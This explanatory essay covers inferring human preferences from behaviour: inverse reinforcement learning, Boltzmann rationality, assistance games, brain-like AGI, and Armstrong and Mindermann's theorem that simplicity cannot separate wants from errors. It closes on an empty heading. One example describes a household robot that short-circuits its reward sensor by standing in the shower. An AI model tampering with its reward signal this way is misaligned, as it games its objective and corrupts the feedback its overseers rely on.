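# Inferring preferences when the model of human rationality is also learned

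## Background: learning what people want, and what a brain-like agent is

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what someone wants by watching what they do. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all find this difficult because an act depends both on what a person wants and on how well the person pursues it. Suppose someone vows on Monday to diet and orders a slice of cake on Thursday. They may like cake more than being slim, and not have meant the vow. Or they may want to keep the diet, and have slipped. A helper needs to know which is true, because helping means making cake easier to get in the first case and easier to avoid in the second.

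Observing someone for longer helps less than one might hope. Watching a person every Thursday for a year would show how often they eat cake after vowing not to, but not whether they do it because they prefer the cake or because their will is weak. A theorem about preference inference generalizes this point.

### Rewards, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions with a number; applied to a person, it stands for what the person wants. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and so amounts to the agent's complete behaviour. Many consequences arrive late, so the agent also needs some way to add up rewards over time. The *value* of a situation or plan is the total reward to expect from it, where a discount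 factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

value = expected sum of (reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …)

A *value function* supplies this number for any situation or plan. An agent that is still learning has only an estimate of it.

Suppose cake brings the dieter 3 units of pleasure tonight and 5 units of regret tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, ordering has a value of 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and the dieter should decline. With γ = 0.5, the value is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the dieter should order. The rewards are the same in both cases, and the calculation doesn't show whether a steep discount on tomorrow is part of what this person wants or a defect in how they choose.

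Reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn a policy, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function behind a record of behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take their definition of the problem from Ng and Russell (2000) and note its key assumption that the actor behaves optimally, choosing whatever brings the largest sum of rewards. This rules out lapses, so if the dieter ordered cake, cake must have been the best choice. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that scores everything zero makes every policy optimal, including the dieter's. The early methods therefore needed a tie-breaking rule to choose one.

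### Noisy rationality

Since nobody is optimal, later methods loosened the assumption. The usual replacement is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. As a formula,

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so that one divides by the total over all available actions to get probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer and closer to a perfect optimiser. If fruit has value 2 and cake has value 1, a person with β = 1 orders cake 27% of the time. With β = 5 the figure falls below 1%.

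Now run the formula backwards, as an observer must. For two options it reduces to

log(P(fruit) / P(cake)) = β × (value of fruit − value of cake)

An observer who sees the person choose cake on 27% of evenings can compute that the left side is 1. That fits β = 1 with a gap of 1 between the values, which describes a rather careless person with a clear preference for fruit. It also fits β = 10 with a gap of 0.1, which describes a careful person who only slightly prefers fruit. Behaviour determines only the product of β and the gap, so in practice the designer chooses β or fixes the scale of the rewards.

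Noisy rationality has a worse problem with the dieter, because its noise doesn't favor any option. For any positive β, the formula assigns a higher value to the option that the person chooses more often. If the dieter chooses cake on four evenings out of five, the formula assigns cake the higher value and gives the vow no weight. The model can treat an occasional slip as a mistake, but not a habit that the person regrets.

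### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to inverse reinforcement learning. First, even if it worked perfectly, a machine that adopted the reward function it learned would want coffee for itself in the morning, rather than want to bring the person coffee. Second, a person who just goes about their business is a poor teacher. For example, someone who brews one cup efficiently never shows the machine where the spare coffee is.

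Their remedy is the *assistance game*, which the paper calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this two-player game, a machine tries to maximize a person's reward without initially knowing the reward function. The game starts with a random draw of a world state and a parameter θ, which fixes the reward function. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the probabilities behind the draw. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice, then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The machine therefore has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it, without anyone programming either motive. The paper proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each candidate reward function, so the machine doesn't need to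 remember the rest of the history.

In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A person who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth only 1. A machine that expects this learns only that θ is above one half. If it started with every θ equally likely, it then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, the same machine would have concluded that paperclips and staples are equally good and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.04 on their own items and gained 3.2 on the machine's.

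So a sensible person will make one of each here, and what the machine should learn from this depends on what it expects of people. If it expects them to act as if alone, one of each is a sign of exact indifference, θ = 0.5. If it expects them to teach, θ may lie anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.55. These expectations come from the *human model*, the part of an agent that predicts or explains what people do. The designer chooses this model, and everything the machine infers about θ depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that fixing the person's policy in advance, as an expert's or a noisy expert's, gives the standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning. Their own optimal solution assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ, and they warn that a real system could not count on this. The person in the game is also assumed to know θ, which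 our dieter may not.

### The brain-like agent

In every case so far, a designer has chosen the model of how people err. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies a kind of agent for which nobody makes that choice. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays he has kept revising, is about a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by methods like those of the human brain, which we will call a *brain-like agent*. Byrnes divides the brain, and by analogy the agent, into two parts.

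The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by Byrnes's estimate. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of innate circuits that supply rewards and reflexes, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape that expands overhead. In an AI, programmers would write the counterpart of the steering subsystem. Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where they can put any reward function they like. This built-in reward function belongs to the agent and is different from the person's reward function, which the agent may or may not manage to infer.

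Within the learning subsystem, the cortex builds a *world-model* by predicting the next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. The world-model consists of many patterns, and patterns among those patterns, that represent things such as grass, debts, waiters, cake and the agent itself. These patterns are unlabeled. The steering subsystem cannot look up "debt" among them, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent debt. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work gives the example of a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague. The scientist's shame comes in large part from innate circuits, which contain no concept of a scientist.

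The agent makes decisions by actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The *actor* proposes a thought or plan, such as "I'll order the cake". The *model* is the world-model, which limits what the actor can propose and predicts what would follow. The *critic* is the value function, which estimates how much reward the thought will lead to. The steering subsystem either accepts this estimate or overrides it using its own information, such as pain. If the thought scores well, it stays and begins to control behaviour. Otherwise it disappears and the actor tries another. When events turn out better or worse than the critic estimated, the critic changes.

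Byrnes gives the example of eating a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before the first bite, the critic predicts nothing special. The taste then reaches the brainstem, whose innate circuits respond far more strongly than the critic predicted. The resulting correction attaches value to the parts of the world-model active at the time, including the thought of eating this cake. Afterwards, an idle thought of prinsesstårta gets a slightly positive score, a workable plan to get some scores higher, and a decision to carry out the plan scores higher still, so the agent moves from thinking about the cake to going to get some.

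Byrnes holds that all human desires, including lofty ones such as compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. On this account, a dieter's vow to diet and craving for food both go back to innate drives, even if the dieter feels the vow as "me" and the craving as an intruder. It seems to follow that somebody with a complete wiring diagram of the dieter's brain would still have to judge which is the want and which is the lapse.

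It is unclear how much of this neuroscience is right. Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If Byrnes is right, we would expect species-specific adaptations to be concentrated there, though the finding does little to show that the cortex starts out blank. In the announcement of his 2026 revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists likely opponents, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who favour innate cognitive modules. The dispute matters for preference inference because engineers might hope to copy an innate module for reading other minds and use it as a ready-made model of humans. A cortex that learns from scratch would give them no such model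 to copy.

### When nobody writes the human model

A brain-like agent has no β that an engineer can find in the code and change, as older systems do. It learns to predict people the same way it learns to predict rivers and traffic, as part of its world-model. It may well become much better at this than the Boltzmann formula. It might learn, for example, that the dieter orders cake mostly after a bad day at work, and never in front of a certain sister. But predictive learning corrects only wrong forecasts. If "wants cake" and "wants to diet but slips" lead to the same forecasts, predictive learning favours neither explanation and doesn't even require the agent to distinguish wanting from slipping. The agent needs that distinction to help the dieter, even though it can forecast without it.

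Adding the distinction afterwards is also hard. Some researchers hope to find it in the learned world-model, but in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* Byrnes warns against relying on that. The world-model may have millions of entries, some as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's skill, and the agent keeps changing them as it runs. Programmers also can't write "give this person what they want" into the reward function, because when they write the code the agent has no concept of the person or of what the person wants. Byrnes also doubts that assistance games would solve the problem.

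Byrnes forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can) will be brain-like, and he knows that few people share this view. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that probably more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects that language models will never get there, and guesses that brain-like superintelligence will arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years.

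The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are built on language models, and their progress has made one of Byrnes's examples out of date. *Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, to show that a valuable prize can go unclaimed for a long time simply because the problem is hard. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives the length of the computer-checked proof as 17 million lines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that a dinner companion suggested the evening before he heard the news that this was still several years off, and that he advised against being sure of such things any more. The proof doesn't refute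 Byrnes's larger point that a simple idea about learning may still be undiscovered. He also uses a different kind of test for AGI, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, given that it will very likely use neural networks anyway. Asterisk concedes that if language models prove sufficient, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to teach AI safety. The puzzle about the dieter would still remain, because a language model also learns its model of people by predicting text, and nobody writes β into that model either.

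A brain-like agent may predict people very well even though nobody has told it how they make mistakes. To help the dieter, it still needs an assumption that determines whether eating the cake reflects a preference or a lapse. Where could that assumption come from, and why should anyone trust it?

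## The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour

### An agent with three buttons

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that no amount of observation can supply that assumption. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* begins with an agent much simpler than a dieter.

The agent, H, lives in a world with three buttons. H can press two of them, left and right, and only an outside observer can press the third, X. H's entire program is to press the left button turn after turn, switch to the right button if the observer presses X, go back to the left if the observer presses X again, and shut off after a large number of turns.

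Three different readings of what H wants fit every move that H will ever make. H's reward may be the number of times it presses the left button, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery, making H act against its wishes. The reward could instead be the number of times H presses the right button, in which case H started out under some constraint and X released it. Or H may enjoy the left button when the number of X presses is even and the right button when it is odd. Then H is always fully rational, and X changes its tastes.

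One reader replied that biology could decide the matter. If pressing the right button lowers H's evolutionary fitness, then X damaged H, and H really wants to press the left. This selects a reading, but only by assuming that whatever lowers an organism's fitness also frustrates its wants, which is not true of people who choose to use contraception.

### Planners, rewards and the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the puzzle as a theorem. A person acts in an environment with a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and the policy π assigns one action to each state. A state may include the person's whole history, so the setting also covers people whose past affects what they do.

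A *planner* p connects wanting to doing. It is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine is given all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information. The machine must find the *endorsed pair*, the compatible pair that matches human judgement of what the person wants and where they err.

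**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. A reward function that scores cake at −1 and everything else at 0 is compatible with the dieter's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that orders cake whatever the reward function. So is a reward function on which the dieter cares only about counting blades of grass. One may object that a planner that ignores its input is hardly a planner, but more plausible planners often fit the behaviour too. If the dieter wants above all to be slim, a planner that chooses well everywhere except at a cake counter also returns the observed policy.

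The second half of the theorem covers the case where the planner is fixed instead. For any policy π that the planner can produce, there is at least one compatible reward function, and the only compatible ones are those that the planner turns into π. This is why inverse reinforcement learning could make progress by assuming an optimal planner.

The same difficulty appears in terms of probability. To judge how well R explains the behaviour, a machine has to average over planners:

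P(π | R) = sum over all p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The first factor is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The second is the prior probability of each planner, which does not come from observed behaviour. Someone who wanted the machine to infer that the dieter's goal is to count grass could put all the prior probability on a planner that returns π for the grass-counting reward function and other policies for all other reward functions.

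The researcher Jessica Taylor had already made this point in the discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), using apples as an example. People may like apples, or they may not like them and irrationally act as if they did. Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine which is true.

### How much a machine could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show a limit on how well a machine can do if it doesn't know the person's reward function and looks for a policy that is tolerable under every possible one. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. For any policy, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

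The result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with unreliable reward sensors. Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Whether it stays in the shower or leaves to bake cakes, the readings it gets there may be the false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise treat human behaviour as a possibly corrupted signal of what the person wants.

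The proof pairs every reward function with its opposite. Suppose a helper serves the dieter either cake or fruit on each of ten evenings. One reward function values each cake at 1 and each fruit at 0, and the opposite one swaps these values. A helper who serves k cakes loses 10 − k if the dieter wants cake, and k if the dieter wants fruit. The two losses add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. Both reward functions are compatible with the dieter's behaviour, so the helper can't learn from observation which loss to expect. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, where the machine can do no better than alternate between them and give up half of the attainable value.

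The most cautious policy has a loss of 5. A helper who picks one compatible reward function and acts only on that one risks losing all 10.

The bound concerns the worst case in a set that contains every reward function, including absurd ones, so it does not imply that a helper will serve this dieter badly. A helper with good grounds for 90% confidence that the dieter wants fruit can serve fruit every evening and lose 1 on average. The theorem shows only that behaviour alone cannot provide those grounds. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the reading has no connection with the truth. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the reading and the truth are related, and a designer could do the same for the planner.

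### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before this that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous. But the ambiguities they knew are either harmless or curable.

Some ambiguity in the reward function is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policy is best. Amin and Singh (2016) call this *representational* unidentifiability in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives.

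*Shaping* by a state potential does more damage. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this leaves the behaviour of a noisily rational person unchanged. The value of every action in state s goes up by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay as they were, and only differences affect the choice. If one knows the discount factor, the environment and the amount of noise, this is also the only ambiguity left in that model.

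For example, suppose someone walks to a café every evening and always gets cake there one step later. With γ = 0.9, the cake may be worth 10 and the walk nothing. Or the walk may be worth 9 and the cake nothing, which is what the formula gives if Φ is −10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Either way, setting out has a value of 9. Closing the café's kitchen would distinguish the two cases, because someone who came for the cake would stay at home, while someone who enjoys the walk would still go. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the rewards up to a constant.

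Economists can rarely change people's circumstances to see how they respond, so they often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which had a known cost. Kang describes this assumption as a mere normalization, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both have a point, because the anchor doesn't limit which choices the model can represent, but a model with the wrong anchor can fit all past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when their circumstances change.

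Amin and Singh call it *experimental* unidentifiability when the observed behaviour would be optimal under reward functions that differ in more than their units. They resolve it by observing the same agent in several environments. If the experimenter can choose the environments freely, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough.

Observing the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity when the planner is also unknown. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which connects its behaviour when the kitchen is open with its behaviour when the kitchen is closed. Without that assumption, a person who stays at home when there is no cake may love walking but be very bad at getting out of the door without an incentive. New environments only reveal more of the policy, and Theorem 1 holds even when the whole policy is known.

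### Cake on 88% of evenings

Noisy rationality makes the problem easy to see in numbers, because its planner has a single unknown, β. As before, choices fix only the product β × Δ, where Δ is now how much better the person likes cake than fruit. For someone who chooses cake on 88% of evenings, the product is about 2. If we allow β to be negative, meaning that the person chooses worse options more often, these pairs all fit:

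| β | Δ | What the pair means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Likes cake a good deal better, and chooses rather carelessly |
| 2 | 1 | Likes cake half as much better, and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2 | Likes fruit better, and usually picks what they like less |

An observer who updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. This works well for comparing values of the product. After 100 evenings with 88 cakes, the odds of a product of 2 against a product of 1 have risen by a factor of about 760. But any two rows of the table give the data the same probability, so their odds never change. An observer who starts out thinking the top row fifty times as probable as the bottom one will still think so after ten thousand evenings.

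Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds the same problem in the human comparisons that developers use to train language models. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one answer are η + β × Δ, where Δ is the difference in quality, β measures how well the rater notices it, and η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any set of choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. A 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that raters miss.

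Data other than choices, such as response times, may help with part of this. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people picked whichever of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits about the size of this gap, but the response time carried 0.035 bits, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the widest gaps. Timing might therefore help to separate the top row of the table from the middle one, but it would not separate the top row from the bottom one, where the gap is just as large but in the opposite direction.

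Varied tasks help in a similar way. If the log-odds are 2 for cake over fruit and 1 for cake over soup, and β is the same in both choices, then the difference in reward between cake and fruit is twice the difference between cake and soup. With enough such choices, an observer can work out the relative sizes of all the rewards. But reversing the signs of β and every reward together leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, because (−β) × (−Δ) = β × Δ.

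Tasks with several steps don't change this. If a person expects to go on choosing noisily, the value of reaching a state is

V = (1/β) × log(sum over actions of exp(β × value of the action))

Reversing the signs of β and all the action values turns V into −V. The sign change therefore carries back from the last step to the first, and every choice keeps its probability.

Only an assumption can exclude the flip. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann formula from a set of axioms, one of which makes β positive by requiring that better actions get higher probability. Pitis calls this axiom a minimal rationality condition, and offers the full set as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, not as findings about people. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which is about adapting models to individual users, requires the weights on the components of reward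 to be non-negative and add up to one. The fixed total fixes the scale, and the ban on negative weights removes the flip. But with that ban, the model cannot represent a user who would prefer less of some component.

Weaker assumptions about how a person behaves are easier to believe, but an observer can infer less from them about the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that their average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then learn the person's favourite action in each state, but not how the other actions compare.

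### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption about the planner or the reward function that one cannot deduce from observation and that favours some compatible pairs over others. Two examples are "β is positive" and "a vow made on Monday counts for more than an order placed on Thursday".

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem. Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". The comparison fits the case of the dieter, because deciding whether the vow or the craving is the real want partly means deciding which to respect. It is less convincing where a want looks like an ordinary fact about someone's mind, as in a poker game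 they describe.

Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has trusted the odds and expects to win. If she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, she has trusted his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call. Examining the procedure in Alice's head could show which one she has. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, whereas if she wants Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below a half.

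Facts about what happens inside a person's head can therefore help where behaviour can't, but only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. The variables in a brain aren't labelled, so interpreting them also requires assumptions. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong went further and treated a full record of someone's brain wiring as just another way of learning their policy. The poker case suggests that this was too strong.

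Assuming that people are rational is also a normative assumption, and it can go badly wrong. In the 2016 discussion, Armstrong imagined someone who reports perfect happiness because a gunman demands it. A machine that assumes people are rational will conclude that the person enjoys being threatened. Most systems in use make a milder assumption. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard methods for learning from human feedback give β a single fixed value. The paper proposes lowering β wherever cognitive biases probably distort people's judgement. That may well be an improvement, but somebody still has to decide which judgements are distorted.

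### Does anyone need to worry about absurd pairs?

A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought the problem was easy to avoid. That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves in the gut instead. The flipped pair implies that they wanted the stabbing. The commenter argued that this one example is enough to reject that pair and many other reward functions, and that a reasonable number of further examples should make the remaining ones safe enough. On this view the theorem is true but isn't much of a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because there are plenty of natural assumptions to make.

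Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, but denied that the remaining ones are all safe. The endorsed pair is one of a vast number, and in his view anyone who keeps adding examples until only that pair remains has in effect specified it by hand. The commenter answered that each test rules out large sets of reward functions at once. That seems right, and it means fewer tests are needed than Armstrong's reply suggests.

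The dieter is a harder case for the commenter. "Wants cake" and "wants to diet but slips" both pass the knife test, and would pass any similar test about cliffs or hot stoves, because each is true of many people. Such tests rule out reward functions that hardly anyone would have acted on, but a helper still has to choose between plausible ones like these.

The knife test is also a normative assumption. It is persuasive because nearly everybody already believes that people don't want to be stabbed, and making a sandwich adds no evidence for that belief. Other constraints that sound just as safe may be false. One participant in the same discussion suggested that people must at least be much better than chance at getting what they want. Another asked what would follow if human activity, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would.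 A machine that trusted the constraint would then infer that people prefer the terrible future.

Armstrong wanted to see the commenter's constraints written out, and suspected they would look trickier as they became more explicit. He had once hoped that a single, very general constraint, a preference for the pair with the shortest description, might be enough.

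## Simplicity as the missing assumption

Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but a scientist whose ten points lie on a straight line will draw the line. Among theories that fit the data equally well, the simpler one is usually the better bet, a principle known as Occam's razor. If the principle also worked for planner–reward pairs, a machine could infer preferences from behaviour using one general assumption, without being given specific assumptions about things like vows or cake.

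### Measuring simplicity in bits

To apply the razor, a machine needs a number for how simple a pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program does much better than listing them. If K(p, R) is the complexity of a pair, a simplicity prior gives the pair a probability in proportion to

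2^(−K(p, R))

so every extra bit halves the probability.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the endorsed pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. The invented language is plainly a cheat, since its designer would already need to know the endorsed pair, but nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language.

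### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann use the observed policy π to build three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate. All three have short descriptions, so a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out.

The *indifferent* pair combines a planner that returns π for every reward function, as in the proof of Theorem 1, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this reading, the dieter wants nothing, so a helper has no reason to do anything.

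The *greedy* pair uses a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the person would do in each state and 0 to everything else. The planner therefore always picks the person's own action, which reproduces π. Under this pair, the dieter is perfectly rational and wanted both to make the vow on Monday and to eat cake on Thursday. A helper can't do better, because the dieter already gets the maximum reward at every step.

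The *anti-greedy* pair reverses both parts. For any planner p, define its negative by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the negated pair produces the same behaviour as the original. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and −R_π gives −1 to everything the person does. On this reading, the dieter hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. A helper who believed this would try to prevent whatever the dieter was about to do.

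### What Propositions 7 and 8 prove

Apart from π itself, these pairs need very little code. A zero function is trivial, and finding the largest number in a list takes a short loop in most languages. Armstrong and Mindermann turn this observation into a condition on the language. They consider converting any compatible pair to each of the degenerate pairs, and any pair to its negative. If none of these four conversions ever adds more than c bits, the language is *c-reasonable*, and it counts as reasonable if c is intuitively small.

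Proposition 7 follows in a few lines. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, and run its planner on its reward function to get π. Then wrap π in one of the three ways just described. The result is at most c bits longer than the pair one started with:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

So no compatible pair, including the endorsed one, can be more than c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs. Proposition 8 concerns negation:

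|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

The bound works in both directions because negating a pair twice gives back the original.

Conjecture 9 is that the endorsed pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Neither proposition implies this, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer arguments for it but no proof. Their first argument is that the endorsed pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An endorsed pair must specify how large this anchoring bias is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People notice biases easily but can't write out their sizes in this much detail.

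Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that an endorsed pair contains information about whoever is judging, in addition to the information in the policy. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, though they grant that this failure proves nothing.

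### Two sets of odds

Suppose a degenerate pair takes 10,050 bits and the endorsed pair takes 10,500. The 450-bit gap makes the prior odds against the endorsed pair 2^450 to 1, a number with 136 digits. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change these odds, and a machine that relied on simplicity alone would put almost all its probability on the wrong answer.

But the figure of 10,500 doesn't follow from Proposition 7. If c is 50, the proposition allows the endorsed pair to be as short as 10,000 bits, which would make the odds 2^50 to 1 in its favour, or about a quadrillion to one. Whether simplicity picks the right pair therefore depends entirely on Conjecture 9.

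Suppose that negating the endorsed pair adds 10 bits. The odds against the negated pair are then 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. On these figures that is an overstatement, because a helper who gives the negated pair a 0.1% chance will nearly always act as if the endorsed pair were true. But Proposition 8 leaves open which of the two is shorter. In another reasonable language the endorsed pair might be 10 bits longer, and the choice of programming language is a poor basis for deciding what people want. The 1,024-to-1 odds also don't help if a degenerate pair is hundreds of bits shorter than both.

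### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are short but disputed the argument for Conjecture 9. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour stores what the dieter wants and how the dieter plans, then applies the planning to the wants. The indifferent planner has to contain π, and the shortest way to write π would then be p(R), which contains the endorsed planner and reward function. Each degenerate pair would therefore consist of the endorsed pair plus some extra code, and a machine that tried the shortest programs first would reach the endorsed pair before any of them.

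Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He did not believe it, and claimed only that the paper gave no good reason to reject it. An endorsed pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate a very complex policy. It may also contain information that the policy lacks and still be no longer than the policy. For example, "twenty nines" is shorter than the number it describes, even though it also shows how to spell "nines".

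He also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into laws and initial conditions, and this split has degenerate rivals too. One can write "laws" that output the recorded history whatever the initial conditions are. If such rivals discredit simplicity as a guide to preferences, they should also discredit it in physics, where most people trust it. Negation has a parallel in physics too, since one can add a pair of cancelling reversals to any theory.

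Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. With unlimited data and computing power they would be finished, but someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide how to split it into preferences and a model of rationality. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that a physicist can use either general relativity or a contrived theory that makes exactly the same predictions, and it doesn't matter which is true. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions from a helper.

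Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed with each of them. He thought simplicity is enough for predicting behaviour but not for splitting it. He accepted that a search for the shortest laws and initial conditions would probably also go wrong, in that its "laws" couldn't be trusted to show what would have happened from a different starting point. If the search did work in physics, he expected this would be because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same wherever it starts. He would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they tried to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

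Shah added that many ways of splitting a policy will have about the same complexity, so the correct one is unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that a theory with a pointless twist is always slightly longer than the same theory without it, so a search for the shortest theory will leave the twist out. This is a good answer when the rivals are copies of the endorsed pair with a twist added, but not when they are structured differently.

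### Biases as extra information

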